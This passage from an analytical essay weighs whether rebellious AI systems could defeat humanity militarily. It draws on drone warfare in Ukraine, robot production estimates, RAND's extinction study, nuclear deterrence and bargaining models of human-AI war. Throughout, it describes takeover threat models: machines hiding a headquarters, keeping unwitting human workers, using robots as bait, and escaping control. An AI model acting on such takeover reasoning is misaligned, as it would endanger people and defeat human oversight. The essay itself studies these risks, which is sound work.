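Other armies hope for a similar effect. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, write that many cheap, adaptable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. Each drone would cost a tiny fraction of what today's military equipment does and would need to be only good enough for its part of the mission.

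But drones also keep Ukraine's own reserves away from the front, so the advantage goes mainly to whichever side can stay in place. Defenders who have to counterattack must cross open ground too.

Iran was similarly able to inflict losses on American forces in 2026 without winning control of the air. Scharre writes that Iranian missiles targeted five refuelling aircraft and that Iran's attacks on American bases killed seven American service members.

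### Attacks without soldiers

Ukrainian units have also reported attacking without sending infantry. In December 2024, the Khartiia brigade said it had assaulted Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only ground robots and flying drones. In July 2025, the Third Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners using drones and explosive-carrying ground robots.

People steered most of these machines from a distance, so the operations show that soldiers don't always have to cross the kill zone themselves. They are weaker evidence about whether machines could decide how to attack. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, describes machines carrying out more and more missions in eastern Ukraine at speeds no person can match, while jamming cuts the links to their operators. It forecasts that autonomous systems will form units the size of a platoon or even a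 battalion and coordinate without people. To go from a few dozen machines to a battalion, these systems would have to solve the coordination problems that AI agents still have in much easier settings.

Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* concludes that recent conflicts are close to fully robotic war but haven't reached it. People are still at risk, and support staff behind the front have become valuable targets. Attacking robots need people or other machines to recharge, repair and rearm them, so a defender who can't stop the robots may be able to strike the workshops where this is done.

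After taking ground, an attacker also has to hold it, which means searching houses, guarding roads and dealing with the people who live there. A drone can't do that once its battery is empty. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues from history that armies can't count on winning with more machines and fewer people. It says that when two technologically equal sides are fighting for survival, each keeps escalating, and in the end only large numbers of people can decide the outcome.

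That argument is fairly strong for wars between states in the near future, where both sides have similar machines and the machines still need human help. It is weaker for a hypothetical war with human-level AI. If robots could do nearly everything a soldier does, more robots might provide the mass that has always come from people. We can't settle this from history, because no past army had that option.

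### Attackers that don't mind losses

Human attackers usually give up long before they are all dead, while a machine force might keep fighting until its last robot was destroyed. The square law gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose 100 defenders withdraw after losing 30, and every defender's position is known. An attacking force that also gives up after losing 30% needs more than 100 fighters to drive them out. A force that accepts total destruction needs only 72, because 72² is slightly more than 100² − 70².

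If the defenders are hidden among 1,000 positions and the attackers fire blind, the same change lowers the number of attackers needed from 343 to 245. In both cases the saving is a bit less than a third. Finding the defenders saves much more. An attacker who knows where they all are needs 100 fighters even if it minds losses, compared with 245 for one that fires blind and doesn't mind them.

Russia's experience in Ukraine also suggests that being willing to lose fighters doesn't by itself break a defence. Russian commanders have accepted losses that most governments would find unbearable, and their troops have still advanced slowly. This is imperfect evidence about machines, because Russian soldiers feel fear and many of them had little training.

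A machine attacker could reduce the number of machines it needs by using some as bait. A defender who fires at an approaching robot may give away his position. Suppose the 100 hidden defenders each fire once at a line of cheap robots and hit half the time. They destroy 50 robots, but the attacker learns where all 100 defenders are. A second force of slightly more than 100 machines is then enough to win, so the attacker has used about 151 machines instead of 447. The players in RAND's tabletop game also used robotic vehicles as bait.

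Defenders can respond to bait by holding their fire or by attacking it with drones launched from several kilometres away. Such drone attacks already work in Ukraine, and they make bait less useful because the launch site may be empty by the time the attacker strikes it. The attacker would then have to trace drones back to their crews, which requires surveillance well behind the front.

Cheap attackers could also use up expensive defences. Global Security Review warns that a country could win individual engagements and still fail strategically if it kept using defences worth millions of dollars against mass-produced weapons. A defender that has 500 interceptor missiles and fires one at each drone will have none left after the 500th. Defenders can respond with cheap interceptors of their own, and then losing machines would matter little to either side.

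Expendable attackers may have their largest effect on the cost of an advance. By Ukraine's figures, Russia suffered 427,000 casualties in 2024. Replacing each of them with a $20,000 robot would have cost about $8.5 billion, or about $2 million per square kilometre captured. A government could pay that sum more easily than it could explain that many casualties. The estimate assumes that a robot would achieve as much as a soldier before the defenders destroyed it, which no robot can do today.

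But money wouldn't make such an advance fast. At Russia's 2024 rate of advance, occupying the rest of Ukraine would take more than a century. To go faster, the attacker would have to send more robots than the defenders could destroy. Ukraine says its drones put roughly 33,000 Russian soldiers out of action in September 2026. If its crews could manage no more than that in a month, about two thirds of an assault force of 100,000 robots would survive the month. The crews could probably destroy more than that, since they spend much of their time searching and would find targets more quickly if there were more of them.

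In the war Karnofsky describes, people might be the attackers. A robot can wait in a cellar for months without food or sleep, and another can replace it if attackers destroy it, so machines holding a town could benefit from hiding at least as much as Ukrainian soldiers do. The people sent to clear them out would care about their own casualties. A data centre would have less protection, because people could bomb it without a ground assault.

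## Could machines supply a war, and would nuclear weapons stop it?

An army that loses robots must replace them to keep fighting, and today people do most of that work. Miners dig the ore, engineers keep power stations running, and technicians replace broken parts in data centres. Chip plants rely on equipment and chemicals from specialised suppliers in many countries. So a common objection to the idea that AI could win is that machines couldn't destroy human society without destroying themselves.

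The objection is convincing when applied to a sudden massacre. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon run short of fuel and operators, and the servers would stop. But an AI force might run on existing supplies, keep people working for it, or wait until robots could do the work.

### Supplies and workers

Chips can last for years. Suppose an AI force holds a data centre with its own power supply, and one chip in ten fails each year. Without replacements, 59% of the chips would still work after five years and 35% after ten. Electricity is a more urgent problem, because a gas power station needs gas every day. Solar panels need much less attention, but need batteries to keep servers running at night. A war would use up drones and ammunition far faster than chips wear out.

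People could fill many of the gaps. Like Shulman, Kokotajlo expects them to do manual work under AI direction at first. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he imagined an AI-run company paying millions of people to work in its factories and building sites, with AI systems guiding unskilled workers through their phones. Kokotajlo has superintelligence in mind, but a human-level system could also coach a builder, since a good human foreman can.

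This works best before a war, when the workers may not know what they are helping to build. Once fighting started, many would leave, and the machines would need committed allies or forced labour. Forced workers can work slowly, damage equipment and pass information to the other side. A chip plant would be especially vulnerable to sabotage, since small faults can ruin its output.

### How fast robots could replace them

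An AI force that waited for automated industry would avoid these problems, but the wait might be long. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated current robot production and the number of robots that factories could make by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible rate |
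|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, but most of the wheeled ones were vacuum cleaners. The humanoids' fast growth is a poor guide to the future because it started from almost nothing. Most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, so customers buy them mainly for research or marketing.

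The main bottleneck for humanoids is precision gearboxes, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six gearboxes of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of the gearboxes went to humanoids. Shulman's idea of converting the car industry to make a billion robots a year would take 6 billion such gearboxes a year, or 2,000 times current output. Manufacturers could use simpler designs, but his figure looks very optimistic for the first few years.

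The factories would also take time to build. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factories would take about 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

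Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage all this, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimates how much difference those robots would make in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people can do but invents no new technology.

He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, along with the buildings and machines each one uses. From these he calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. Today, new factories are of little use without workers to staff them, and people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. With robot workers, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. If the economy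 reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

The start would be slower, because the automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after human-level AI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production could reach tens of millions within a few years. That is higher than Denain and Rivière's range for humanoids, but it includes many simpler machines.

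Kokotajlo thinks a robot economy might eventually double every few weeks, and he points out that grass does so with little more than sun and water. This is an argument about what physics allows, not a reason to expect human-level engineers to design such a system soon.

Binder's figures apply to an economy in which every industry can buy from every other, but an AI force cut off from human suppliers would lack some industries entirely. He finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of chips and robots would hardly slow growth, but this doesn't cover a force that can't buy chip-making equipment at all. That force would have to build the equipment itself, after first making the necessary tools and materials.

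The initial size of the machines' economy would also matter. If a separate machine economy started with a thousandth of the world's industrial output and doubled every year, it would take about ten years to match today's total. For most of that time, human industry could produce far more weapons. Machines that were already running much of the human economy when they rebelled would start from a much better position.

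### What people could cut off

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But in a war, the people doing those tasks could refuse. If only a few thousand electricians could repair the power grid's transformers, their refusal might affect the outcome more than an army would.

People could cut off several things, at very different costs to themselves:

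- Power to particular data centres. This would stop the machines there almost at once, and people would lose whatever services the site provided.
- Chips and spare parts. Existing machines would keep running, so the effect might take years, and human-owned systems would also go without.
- Data networks. Copies at different sites would lose touch with each other, but people would lose phones, card payments and much of their own command and control.
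- The whole grid. This would stop any machine without its own generator, but it would also shut down water pumps, hospitals and cold stores, and could kill many of the people it was meant to protect.

Targeted cuts do much less harm, but people have to know which buildings to target, which would be difficult if the machines had a hidden headquarters like the one described in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Cuts also do more harm as people come to depend on AI. A government that acted early might lose some software services, but if it waited until AI ran its freight and payments, it could leave its cities without food.

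### RAND's study of human extinction

Extinction is a much harder goal than victory. Karnofsky counts it as defeat if machines enslave or contain everyone, and an army can lose a war with most of its soldiers still alive. In 2025 a small team at RAND studied whether AI could kill every human being. Its leader, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

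The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and spread out. The researchers examined three ways AI might try to kill everyone, without considering whether it would want to.

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The nine nuclear states have over 12,000 warheads, which isn't enough to hit everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
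- An engineered pandemic was a plausible route to extinction. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI system would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
- Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, because people could move, even to the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but an AI system would need industrial quantities of them and would have to escape international monitoring.

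The team's hypothesis held for nuclear weapons but not clearly for the other two threats. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and couldn't happen by accident, but that the idea wasn't absurd.

In every case, the AI system would have to do four things: aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people. The fourth is necessary because some people would survive the collapse of society, and the system would have to go after them without relying on human workers such as electricians.

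An AI system trying only to win would not need to do all of this. It could stop once governments surrendered, and spare the people it still needed, such as electricians. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that machines in permanent control could take as long as they liked to build their own industry and then kill everyone, perhaps by turning some people against others. This answers the point about survivors fairly well, but it assumes that the machines have already won and can never lose control, so it doesn't help us decide whether they could win.

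### Second strike and the search for submarines

Nuclear weapons deter attacks because even a nuclear exchange that leaves survivors would be a disaster for any government. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after the enemy has struck first. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say this threat played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

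If second strikes remain possible, a state with AI-run forces could win battles against a nuclear power, but trying to conquer it would be hugely risky. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this case on the podcast 80,000 Hours. As Rodriguez summarises their view, nuclear deterrence matters more to global security than the economic or conventional military boost from AI. Winter-Levy pointed out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are limits on how hard the United States can push Russia. Deterrence protects only the nine nuclear states and any allies they are willing to defend.

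Aschenbrenner disagrees. Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that the advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence even without robots. He thinks an attacker's main obstacle has been cost, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford huge numbers of radar satellites, which can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions. Underwater drones could take over the tracking. The satellites could also look for the lorries that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Any missiles that survived a first strike would face tens of thousands of interceptors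 in orbit.

By his own numbers, this looks harder than he suggests. To show how AI could change the balance, he imagines a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold cut he forecasts would lower it only to $1 million, the same as the missile.

Even that tenfold cut would be difficult. At the two launch companies Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of today's level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut what they spend on building and launching rockets by about 70 to 80%. That may be possible, because some of this spending also goes to office work and Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper, but it seems unlikely without better robots.

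Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue mainly from how certain an attacker would have to be, and less from cost. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. If a country has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each, at least one survives about 40% of the time. To be 99% sure of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each. A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

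Defenders can lower those chances cheaply and without AI as good as the attacker's. They can play recordings of submarines underwater, hang netting over roads, build decoy lorries, or drive the real ones faster.

An attack on command networks might delay retaliation, but some states have planned for losing them. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to respond if its leaders were dead. The attacker also couldn't test its malicious software on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war.

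Missile defence also has trouble with large numbers of targets. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors.

None of this guarantees that submarines will stay hidden. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Lalwani also accepts that a very fast rise in AI capability could change the calculation, because the defender would have no time to respond. If human-level AI develops over several years, the ability to launch a second strike seems likely to survive.

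States' fear of losing their ability to strike back could be dangerous even if they keep it. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions, and rely more on launching missiles as soon as they detect an attack. In the Texas National Security Review, Horowitz (2026) argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. These states might give AI systems some of the control over nuclear forces that RAND's team thought a hostile AI would have to gain for itself.

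### An opponent without cities

A government at war with AI systems would have no clear target for retaliation. It could aim at data centres, power stations and robot factories, but many of these might be near human cities or in countries that had done nothing wrong. If the rebellion began on a country's own servers, the government would have to fire at its own territory, and copies of the AI systems hidden on rented machines elsewhere might survive. People would still have cities to lose, so machines that gained control of a few warheads could deter people more easily than people could deter them.

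This advantage would shrink as the machines grew stronger. A large machine army needs power stations, mines and factories, which are hard to move or hide. As the machines replaced human industry with their own, they would have more that people could destroy. If they still depended on human industry, a nuclear war would destroy their supplies. Early on, when they were only software on scattered servers, good investigators would be more useful against them than nuclear weapons.

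A threat can influence an AI system that feels no fear if the system wants something it couldn't get without its computers. But a group of copies like Shulman's superorganisms might accept losing nearly all its members if enough survived to rebuild.

### Whether people and machines could make peace

Most conflicts don't end in war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether this would also prevent war between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides compete for resources and can either fight over them or divide them.

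Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and war would destroy 20 of that value. Each side expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 80 = 56, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Nobody can convert a test score into a chance of winning a war, and the two sides would have no previous wars with each other to learn from. Many people might also assume that machines will always obey, and so put their own chance of winning close to 100%.

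Even if the two sides agreed about their current chances of winning, those chances could change. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning today but only a 10% chance in ten years, and what is at stake is worth 100 in each period. A war would reduce that to 80 in each period, and the winner would keep it all.

- If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 in each period, or 144 in total.
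- If they make peace, the machines could let them have the whole 100 in the first period. In the second, the machines could expect 72 from fighting, so they would leave people at most 28. The total is 128.

People would do better to attack now than to wait, even though peace would destroy nothing. The machines could promise them a larger share later, but once the machines were stronger, nothing would make them keep the promise. The machines might also foresee the attack and strike first. Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. Agreeing to an off-switch would immediately weaken the machines, while a right to improve themselves would make them stronger.

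A deal is easier to reach if the change is slower. If people's chance of winning fell only from 90% to 60%, the machines could expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 from fighting later and might leave people as much as 68. Peace could then be worth up to 168 to people, compared with 144 from war. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually, but worries that AI abilities will jump suddenly. In a physical war, however, the machines' chances would also depend on robots and factories, which take years to build. A sudden improvement in hacking would make a deal harder to reach.

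Trade could also help prevent war for a while. Goldstein notes that a rising power has less reason to demand new terms when it has a productive trading relationship with the other side. Machines that needed human miners and electricians would have such a relationship, but it would matter less to them as robots took over those jobs.

If war broke out anyway, the two sides might still want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, while its opponent gets 0.3. So each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents find such limits by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Goldstein fears that people and machines would share few such stopping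 places, because AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for an enemy to spare.

They might have more in common than he suggests. Both sides need electricity, so they could agree not to attack power stations. They could also observe different limits. People could spare certain data centres as long as the machines spared cities, though this would be hard to sustain if those data centres were also directing drones. AI systems that had learned from human writing would also know what limits people had observed in earlier wars.

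Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI, measuring its abilities better, and perhaps letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. He also suggests giving them territory, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But territory would also give them the protected base that Karnofsky expects hostile machines to seek.
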